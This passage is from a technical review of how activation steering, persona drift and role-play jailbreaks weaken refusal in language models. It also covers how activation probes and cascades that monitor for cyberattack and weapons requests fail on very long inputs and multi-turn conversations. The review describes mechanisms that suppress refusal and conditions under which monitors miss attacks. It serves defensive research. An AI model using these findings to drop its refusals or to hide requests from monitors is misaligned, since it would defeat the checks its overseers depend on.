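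Later text can undo the effect of an edit to a model's activations, even though the edited activation is still there. Guo and colleagues repaired the attention key of an updated value in Pythia-160M, a very small model. The repair corrected 92.8% of the model's errors when the question came right after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came in between, including a later mention of the old value.

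The effect of steering in one turn also does not always carry over into the next. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed the setting of one neuron between turns to make a character warmer or cooler. The tone moved in the planned direction at 18 to 21 of 24 switches, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. The character became warm again even though its cooler replies were still in the context.

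### Refusal is still untested late in a conversation

These multi-turn tests steered topics, values or style, except for work that limits activations along the "assistant axis", a direction for the model's default character. *DIAL* comes close to testing refusal in one single-turn test. When the prompt asked Phi-4 14B to play an evil character, the model refused and scored an average of 0 out of 100 for evil. When only the adapter received the instruction, the average rose to 24.4. The researchers did not run standard tests with harmful requests. Zhu and Zhu did, but only for single replies.

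It is unknown whether adding a refusal vector at turn 50 still makes a model refuse, or whether removing it still makes the model comply. The results for topics suggest that a fixed vector may keep pushing in the intended direction while the text gets worse. A model that keeps repeating itself also fails to give harmful instructions, so a test that counts every reply without harmful content as a refusal would make the vector look effective when it had only broken the model. Researchers would have to score refusal and fluency separately, and include harmless requests to see whether the model can still answer them.

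## How persona drift bears on refusal

A chat model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. A long conversation might draw the model into another character, moving its activations away from those of the default assistant. This movement, called persona drift, might make the model stop refusing even if the user never argued against refusal. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but on different models and with different activation directions.

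### Building the assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how far a model is from its default character. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 replies per role from each model.

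Averaging the activations over all the tokens of the replies gives one vector for each role. The same questions with an ordinary system prompt, or with none, give a vector for the default assistant. At each layer, the assistant axis is

a = mean(default replies) − mean(role vectors)

Like the refusal direction, *a* is a difference of means, but it is computed from the reply instead of the last tokens before it. The second mean includes only replies that a judge model rated as fully in character. A high projection on *a* means that the model is answering much like its default self.

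Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the role vectors differ most. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the assistant axis was above 0.71 in all three models. Closeness to the assistant therefore seems to be the main way these models distinguish characters, and not just a product of the subtraction that defines the axis.

### Which conversations move a model

To see how position on the axis changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

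Conversations about coding and writing caused only slight drift, and the models mostly stayed within the assistant's range. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three models well away from it. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for a particular creative voice, and Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

Low projections followed messages that asked the model to reflect on its own workings, describe its experiences or write in a specific voice, and messages that disclosed emotional distress. High projections followed requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice.

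Lu and colleagues then tried to predict the position of each reply from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. If so, drift doesn't have to build up slowly, and a practical question could bring the model back at once.

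These figures don't show whether the latest message alone determines the position. In a therapy-like conversation, the latest message also reveals what the earlier ones were about, so the history may have contributed. But the 10% is compatible with the latest message alone determining the position. If it did, and the positions of neighbouring replies had a correlation of c, the latest message would explain only (1 − c)/2 of the variance in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message. With c = 0.8, that is 10%. A better test would be to send the same message after different conversations.

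The finding about coding may not extend to everything a model says during a coding session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents. They copied a session at a given point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. For comparison, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the sessions.

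In the one session that Ding and colleagues used to compare models, 17 of 23 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real work than after the filler. The gap was often there at the earliest measurement, and replacing the history with a summary didn't reliably remove it. Length alone can't explain the gap, since the filler was equally long. But the questions were about the model itself, the kind of message that caused persona drift in the experiments of Lu and colleagues. Coding may keep a model in character only while the user keeps asking about code. Ding and colleagues focused on the style of the answers, so a lower score doesn't mean a model had become less likely to refuse.

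### Harmful replies far from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether persona drift is linked to harmful replies, using two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, in 2,750 combinations. The second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring these correlations, position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful replies.

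Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A low projection therefore indicates a higher risk of harmful replies but doesn't reliably predict them. Lu and colleagues also induced the drift in this test with a role prompt one turn earlier. They didn't ask the 440 questions of models that had drifted during a long therapy-like or philosophical conversation.

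They also steered the models towards the assistant while using 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned a harmful character. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions without the character. Steering reduced harmful replies significantly, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases, the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. Steering thus seems to affect the kind of help the model gives more than whether it refuses, so a refusal monitor might miss most of the change.

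### Activation capping

Constant steering can make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis is too low. With a scaled to length one and a threshold τ, the rule is

h' = h − min(h·a − τ, 0) a

Let a = (1, 0) and τ = 3. Despite its name, the rule sets a minimum of τ on the component along a, so it leaves the activation (5, 2) unchanged and changes (1, 2) to (3, 2).

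Lu and colleagues applied capping at every token in later layers (46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama). Harmful replies to the jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A summary by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. If a 60% reduction applied to the success rates above, 26% to 35% of the attacks would still work. Capping might do somewhat less well against new attacks, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests.

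One of their case studies suggests that refusal may return as the model returns to the assistant persona. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's projection started low, and it answered a series of unethical questions. Ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, gradually brought the projection back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. But this was a single conversation, and the user hadn't asked about the passport earlier, so Qwen may just be more likely to refuse that question than the others.

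In other case studies, simulated users became delusional or suicidal, and the models encouraged them. With capping, the replies were more careful. These cases matter for safety but provide little evidence about refusal, because the models mainly failed by affirming the user's beliefs or missing a crisis. Lu and colleagues also note that their users were simulated and that they did not test reasoning or frontier models.

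### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied a persona direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find a "compliant persona" direction, they wrote eight system prompts that tell the model to answer fully and directly, and eight that tell it to withhold information. They then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last prompt token. They added this direction at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful prompts. In further runs, they kept the steering but also removed either the persona direction or a random direction at a single layer.

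| Intervention | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful reply | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 38.3% |
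| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 32.3% |

Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% when the persona was added, but it didn't comply with all the requests it stopped refusing. With the persona, 56.2% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and many of these were incoherent or off topic.

The recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhong and Li removed the direction at the same layer where they had just added it. With v as the persona direction scaled to length one,

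(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v)v = h − (h·v)v

The steering strength α cancels out, so removing the direction at layer 20 gives the same result whether or not the model was steered. Removing it at layer 18 does not affect the added vector, because the vector is added afterward.

Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. The added vector must therefore have most of its effect on refusal after layer 22. Removing the persona direction at layer 24 recovered only about half of the lost refusals.

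It is less clear that the direction represents a persona. Some of the withholding prompts explicitly tell the model to refuse or to treat every question as dangerous. The direction is therefore partly a contrast between instructions to answer and instructions to refuse, so it isn't surprising that adding it suppresses refusal. The direction may be another of the many that affect the same refusal mechanism.

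Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector can't simply cancel the refusal signal, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But even at a small cosine, a long vector can have a large effect. Adding a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal projection by 3.6. Zhong and Li don't report the refusal projection after steering, so the persona vector could still partly cancel the signal.

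### Computed but not expressed

Zhong and Li believe the steered model still computes a refusal signal in its earlier layers, but the persona stops it from reaching the reply. They base this partly on a test in which they added the refusal direction as well as the persona. Adding it at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%.

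The result at layer 14 is hard to interpret because a safety classifier labeled 98.1% of those replies unsafe, but a second judge gave them an average score of only 0.01 out of 3 for usable harmful information. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the refusal direction early may cause a separate kind of failure.

If a persona suppresses refusal only in later layers, a probe at an earlier layer would still give a high refusal reading when the model is about to comply. A monitor could use that reading to flag harmful requests even when the persona had suppressed the refusal. But a monitor that used a high reading to predict refusal would be wrong in the dangerous cases, where the model complies with a harmful request.

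The experiment can't show that earlier layers are more reliable for reading refusal in a real conversation. A change at layer 20 cannot affect layers 1 to 19 at the prompt tokens, so it left any refusal signal there intact. But conversation history acts through attention from the first layer onwards, so it could weaken the signal in the early layers too.

Role-play prompts offer a more realistic test. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones inside the same persona, scenario and instructions. Let r be the difference between the mean activations of the two groups without the role-play, and δ the difference with it. The share of the original contrast that remains is

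(δ·r) / |r|²

A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. In successful attacks, the contrast stayed strong at the request tokens but weakened at the template tokens that open the reply. Reversing selected changes at those template tokens restored refusal.

This supports part of the idea that a model can recognise harm without acting on it, though here the signal weakens from one token position to another. A monitor might therefore work better if it read the signal at the request tokens rather than in an early layer at the end of the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues used single prompts, so it isn't known whether the contrast at the request persists through a long conversation.

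### Does drift lead to lost refusal?

It is tempting to combine these findings into one explanation, in which conversation moves the model away from the assistant, a more compliant persona takes over, and the persona blocks refusal. But Zhong and Li imposed their persona by steering, without any conversation, and Lu and colleagues never measured the refusal direction. The directions don't fit together well either. Zhong and Li computed their own version of the assistant axis for their two models and found these cosines at layer 20:

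| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and assistant axis | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Refusal and assistant axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The compliant persona lies slightly towards the assistant end of the axis, so it is not the assistant's opposite, while the refusal direction lies slightly towards the other end. If an activation in Llama moved 10 units away from the assistant exactly along the axis, its projection on the compliant persona would fall by 1.0 and its refusal projection would rise by 1.2. Based on the geometry alone, drift should make refusal slightly more likely. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) likewise reports that the shift caused by a role-play prompt points towards refusal in the transformers it tested, but away from refusal in other types of model.

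Persona drift could still explain the loss of refusal despite these cosines. Later layers may respond to a character in ways that the angles between directions don't show, and a real conversation doesn't have to move activations exactly along the axis. The models also differ in size, with 7 to 8 billion parameters in one study and 27 to 70 billion in the other. But the full sequence, in which conversation causes persona drift and the drift causes the model to stop refusing, is unproven.

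Testing whether persona drift reduces refusals would require measuring both in the same conversations. A researcher could hold a therapy-like conversation, copy it at several turns, and add the same harmful request to each copy. They would then record the model's position on the assistant axis, its refusal projection and its reply, and compare these with the results after neutral text of the same length. If refusals fell as the model drifted, and activation capping restored them, that would be good evidence that drift was the cause.

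### Refusal over a hundred rounds

The longest behavioural test of personas and refusal found a change in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran dialogues of over 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary questions and tasks, such as travel plans and recipes. At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers gave the model the harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest.

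At the start of a dialogue, models playing a character refused fewer harmful requests than the same models without one. As the dialogue went on, they refused more and became more like the models without a character. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused after 102 rounds.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the character's description, so the model returns to its default behaviour. Assigned characters can fade much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a Llama-2 model drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

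The effect of drift on refusal may therefore depend on the persona the model starts with. A model that begins in a permissive character can drift back towards the assistant and refuse more, while one that begins as the assistant might drift away and refuse less.

Late in the dialogues, models refused more harmful requests in interviews than in ordinary tasks, even though they stayed in character better in interviews. If closeness to the assistant determined refusal, they should have refused fewer. Refusals of harmless requests also rose during the interviews, while they fell during the task dialogues, so the interviews may have made models more reluctant to answer in general.

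Because a round can be longer in one kind of dialogue than in the other, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also plotted their results against the number of tokens. The differences between interviews and tasks remained, so token count doesn't explain them. Within a dialogue, though, length and content grow together, and the study had no neutral padding to separate their effects. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits, so the description was still in the input when the characters faded. The study recorded only replies, so it isn't known whether the refusal projection rose along with the refusals.

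## Activation probes on very long inputs

Many of the readings discussed so far come from one token, usually the last one before the reply. A monitor that has to find a harmful request anywhere in a long document usually scores every token, then combines the scores into one number (pooling). Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests on inputs of about 900,000 tokens. One probe missed 99% of the attacks and another missed 3%, and most of the difference seems to come from pooling.

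### From many scores to one verdict

Suppose that a linear probe gives token j the score sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b. For an input of n tokens, the monitor computes a pooled score and flags the input if that score is above the threshold. These are the main methods:

| Method | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Moving average | The largest mⱼ, where mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)) |
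| Maximum | The largest sⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest value of (sₜ + … + sₜ₊ₖ₋₁) / k for any k tokens in a row |

Attention pooling works like a small attention head. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains the query vector q together with the classifier's weights.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the moving average in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They noted that a mean probe does worse on long inputs because the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. They trained an ordinary mean probe and changed only the pooling at inference. They set α to 0.5, which puts 75% of the weight on the latest two tokens, so the result is close to a maximum with slight smoothing.

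A probe that reads only the last token needs no pooling, but it relies on the model's attention to carry the evidence to that token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to improve this probe by ending the input with a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information, then reading the last token of the question. It did about as well as the moving average but took more compute, because the model had to process the extra text.

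### Dilution and stray alarms

Take an input with 50 harmful tokens that each score +4, while every other token scores −0.2. In an input of 500 tokens, the mean is

(50 × 4 − 450 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.22

In an input of 900,000 tokens, the scores of the other tokens sum to about −180,000, and the mean score is about −0.2. With a threshold of zero, the monitor flags the short input and misses the long one, although the harmful tokens have the same scores in both.

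Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. The harmful tokens raise the mean by 210/n, which is 0.42 in the short input and 0.0002 in the long one. If the scores of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The harmful tokens therefore raise the mean by about nine standard deviations at 500 tokens, but by only about a fifth of a standard deviation at 900,000, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between harmless inputs.

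Attention pooling delays the problem but does not prevent it. If q·h is 5 higher for each harmful token than for the others, the harmful tokens get 94% of the attention in the short input and 0.8% in the long one, and the pooled score falls from 3.76 to −0.17. The probe's attention to the harmful tokens is diluted as the input gets longer, in the same way as the model's own attention.

The maximum stays at +4 however long the input is, but every added token is another chance for a false alarm. If harmless tokens cross the threshold independently, once in a million tokens, the chance that at least one does so is

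1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a probe gives a false alarm on one token in a million, and each token is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.05% for an input of 500 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Keeping the chance at 0.05% for the longer input would require a rate of one false alarm in 1.8 billion tokens. Real tokens aren't independent, and if false alarms came in runs of ten at the same overall rate, the chance for the longer input would fall to about 9%.

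Rolling means are a compromise. With windows of ten tokens, the 50 harmful tokens still give a pooled score of +4 at any length, but a single stray token at +4 among others at −0.2 gives a window mean of only 0.22. The moving average with α = 0.5 reaches 1.9 on the same stray token, which would cause a false alarm at a threshold of 1.

### Long inputs in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks because harmful requests in this area closely resemble useful ones. For example, a security worker may ask how a past breach happened or ask the model to check a program for weaknesses. The researchers monitored what users sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash by reading activations from one layer halfway through the model.

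The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For the long tests, the researchers took coding questions or attack requests and added program code from public repositories until the input nearly filled the million-token window. They put the attack request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. Only one probe, which served as a comparison, was trained on inputs like these.

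They also set each probe's threshold on short prompts, minimising a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The long inputs therefore test whether the probes' readings stay stable as inputs get longer.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
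| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
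| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean probe and the attention probe worked reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly all attacks in long ones. In the results table, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 87.88% of the attacks, which is what dilution predicts. This contradicts the paper's text, which says the attention probe flags too much on long contexts.

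Some maximum-based probes had the opposite problem and flagged too many harmless inputs. The one with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, so its detections are weak evidence that it recognised the attacks. Results for maximum-based probes also varied widely between training runs, which may explain part of the gap between 8% and 82%.

The researchers selected a probe that takes the maximum of rolling means, with attention inside each window. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it isn't linear. Each of its ten heads then gives token j a value vⱼ and a positive weight aⱼ, and computes for each window of ten tokens

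window score = (sum of aⱼvⱼ in the window) / (sum of aⱼ in the window)

The denominator covers ten tokens instead of 900,000, so text elsewhere in the input can't dilute the score.

The 3.03% miss rate is a rough estimate. The miss rates for the probes trained on short prompts are all whole multiples of 1/231, so the test probably contained 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The researchers also chose this probe after comparing test results. It clearly beat the older designs, but they found no reliable difference between it and their other leading probes.

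One of those probes came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. The probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs. But the feedback AlphaEvolve received during the search included errors on some long inputs, so its probe is weaker evidence that a design can extend from short prompts to long ones by itself.

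The selected probe's low false positive rate also shows that real tokens are far from independent. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 1.23% of harmless inputs at 900,000 tokens. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and each 1,000-token stretch of a long input had the same independent chance of a false alarm, the second rate would have been nearly 100%. False alarms must therefore be concentrated in certain inputs. The harmless long inputs were almost entirely program code, which may rarely trigger this probe, so a million tokens of security manuals would be a harder test.

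### Whether pooling or the activations failed

A probe can miss a harmful request in a long input because pooling hides the request's high score, or because the activations have changed so much that the score is no longer high. The Gemini results mostly support the first explanation.

The clearest comparison is between the two linear probes, which share a training procedure based on the mean but pool the scores differently afterwards. Replacing the mean with a moving average reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. False alarms rose to 13.55%, still far below the 98% of attacks that the probe caught. A change in pooling could not have produced this gap unless the harmful tokens still scored higher than ordinary code.

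The attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks when trained on short prompts, but only 1.34% when trained on long inputs. The activations at this layer must therefore still contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of input apart. This result alone doesn't show whether that information had moved to a different direction. A large move is unlikely, however, because the selected probe was trained only on short prompts and still worked.

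In some of the attacks, the request comes at the very start, so the causal mask prevents the code after it from affecting the request's activations. If a mean probe catches such a request alone but misses it with code added, pooling must have caused the failure. These attacks are also an easy test for the selected probe. But if the three placements were equally common, about 154 of the 231 attacks came after a large amount of code, and the probe missed fewer than 5% of those even if all seven misses were among them.

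*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Harmless sentences lowered a mean harm score below the threshold, but harmful and harmless inputs remained easy to separate.

The activations may still change in long inputs. Kramár and colleagues report error rates, and a request's score could fall from 6 to 4 without changing the verdict. A direct test would run the same request alone and after 900,000 tokens of code, then compare the scores of the request's tokens. The probes also detect a harmful request at the tokens where it appears, and they don't measure whether the model will refuse. A refusal reading at the last token can still weaken if the model's attention doesn't carry information about the request to that token.

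This difference may explain why the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested did badly on long inputs, since those guards classify the input at the last token, while a probe can read the request at its own position. Chen and colleagues improved the guards by cutting the input into chunks and checking each one, which is roughly equivalent to using rolling windows with a probe. A version that adjusted its settings to the length of the input raised the average result of six guards by 22% across their benchmarks.

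### Training on long inputs

Training the attention probe on long inputs may fix it, but in the Gemini study this made training 22 times as expensive.

Most of the extra work in training a probe on very long inputs comes from moving data. A probe trains on stored activations, and each token has thousands of numbers. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a single input of 900,000 tokens take up about 7 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues could load all the activations for short prompts once, but the full set for long inputs didn't fit in their processors' memory, so they built a system that kept loading parts of it during training.

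The attention probe trained on long inputs had only a slightly lower overall weighted error (2.38%) than the AlphaEvolve probe (2.53%) and the selected probe (2.64%). A developer who wants to try hundreds of designs may reasonably prefer pooling that works without long training data. A company that trains one probe for a widely used model might still find the 22-fold cost acceptable, since the probe is tiny.

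### Sensitive words in harmless text

Pooling that favours the highest scores has another weakness, which has little to do with length. A chemist or biologist may use many of the same terms as someone planning an attack. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for chemical and biological threats often responded to a few such terms in harmless conversations. This happened even though earlier developers had included a good deal of harmless scientific text in the training data. (A token with massive activations might produce a similar spike, though this is untested.)

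The proposed remedy is to require more evidence. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16-token windows and then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. Training also penalizes uneven scores among the suspicious parts of harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes of the same kind.

A single token can fill all eight places under the rule of eight windows, because the windows overlap and one token lies in up to 16 of them. If that token scores +20 and all others score −0.2, each of the 16 windows has a mean of 1.06, and so the mean of the top eight is also 1.06. The improvement probably comes from how the rule and the penalty shape the probe during training, since the deployed version uses a moving average instead.

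The exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. On another set of tests, which used texts of about 300 tokens, the new probe sometimes performed slightly worse than the best alternative. The researchers suggest that short texts give the probe less chance to find sustained evidence, though those tests also used vaguer definitions of harm.

Evidence from a different task also favours pooling that picks out the strongest signals. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in long answers. In Mistral-Nemo, max pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 AUC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. In every condition, max pooling also beat probes that read one fixed token, averaged over repeated runs. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results can't show whether false alarms increased with length.

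### Cascades

A probe doesn't have to make the final decision. In a cascade, it screens every input and passes some of them to a slower and more accurate classifier, usually a language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost per input as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the second classifier

where f is the share of harmless inputs that the probe passes on. (Harmful inputs are too rare to affect the total much.) If the probe costs almost nothing and f is 5%, the cascade costs about a twentieth as much as running the language model on everything. With very long inputs, f should be a share of tokens, because reading one input of 900,000 tokens costs at least as much as reading 900 inputs of 1,000.

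The Gemini cascade accepts an input if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the language model. A version that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, and another beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap considerably, so the cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

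Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into one error figure for the cascade. Its error rates on long inputs can be roughly estimated by assuming that the second classifier, Flash, makes the final decision on everything the probe flags, and that the selected probe and Flash make independent errors at the rates in the table. The cascade would then wrongly flag a harmless input only if both did, which would happen about 0.009% of the time. But it would miss an attack if either did, so the miss rate would rise to 8.9%, higher than for the probe alone. Lowering the probe's threshold would recover some of these attacks but send more text to Flash.

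The second classifier, a language model, cannot catch an attack that the first never passes on. A mean probe gives a diluted attack almost the same score as harmless code, so it would have to pass on nearly all long inputs to catch the attack. The language model can also fail on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks, and Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that current frontier models overlook dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts.

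### Probes in deployed systems

The Gemini study informed probes that Google has deployed against cyberattacks. The most detailed public account of a deployed system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cascade that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first stage is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer while the model writes. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion. Reading all the layers worked better than reading fewer.

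Training such a probe raises its own version of the pooling problem, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words and only later differ. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half of the exchanges that begin this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ and weight the training error at position t in proportion to

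exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

Here τ is a constant that sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms.

In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which needs only one stored number. When the score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score combines both:

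final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% more computation.

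These figures are weak evidence about very long inputs. For its analysis of probe designs, the study cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, about 1/45 of the length in the Gemini tests. A system that reacts the first time a moving average crosses the threshold is also using a maximum over time, so its false positive rate should rise with length. The 0.05% rate is an average over ordinary traffic, and the rate for the longest exchanges could be much higher.

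Other systems also use probes. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag potential misuse of Claude in cybersecurity. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, probes monitor that model for three categories of use. OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive domains to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The company NeuralTrust describes these classifiers as part of a cascade that pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether it should continue. The Gemini study still seems to be the only public source of error rates for safety probes at close to a million tokens.

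### Errors in multi-turn conversations

Better pooling helped much less with conversations. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic dialogues in which a user begins with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious after several turns. They also tested harmless dialogues on similar subjects and used the same thresholds as before.

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless dialogues flagged |
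|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, compared with 3% of the attacks hidden in code. The false positive rates are rough because they come from only 61 harmless dialogues, seven of which the selected probe flagged.

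Dilution can't be the main reason for the missed attacks, because the selected probe had largely overcome it in much longer inputs. Training on long inputs didn't solve the problem. The training set may have had too few multi-turn attacks, with only 41. The evidence may also be spread over several turns, so that no ten tokens look especially harmful. A later token's activation can in principle reflect the whole conversation, but a probe trained almost entirely on single requests may not have learned to use that information.

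The conversation might also have changed how the model represents the request, as in the experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues. The Gemini results can't separate these explanations. A developer could first train the same probe on a few thousand conversations instead of 41 and, if the errors persisted, score the final request with and without the earlier turns.

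## Monitors that follow a whole conversation

The selected Gemini probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, although it caught nearly all the attacks hidden in long stretches of code. It detects a few suspicious tokens in a row and does not use the change in activations from one turn to the next. Some newer detectors use that change, on the theory that an attacker has to steer a conversation through several stages, which should move the model's activations further than ordinary chat does.

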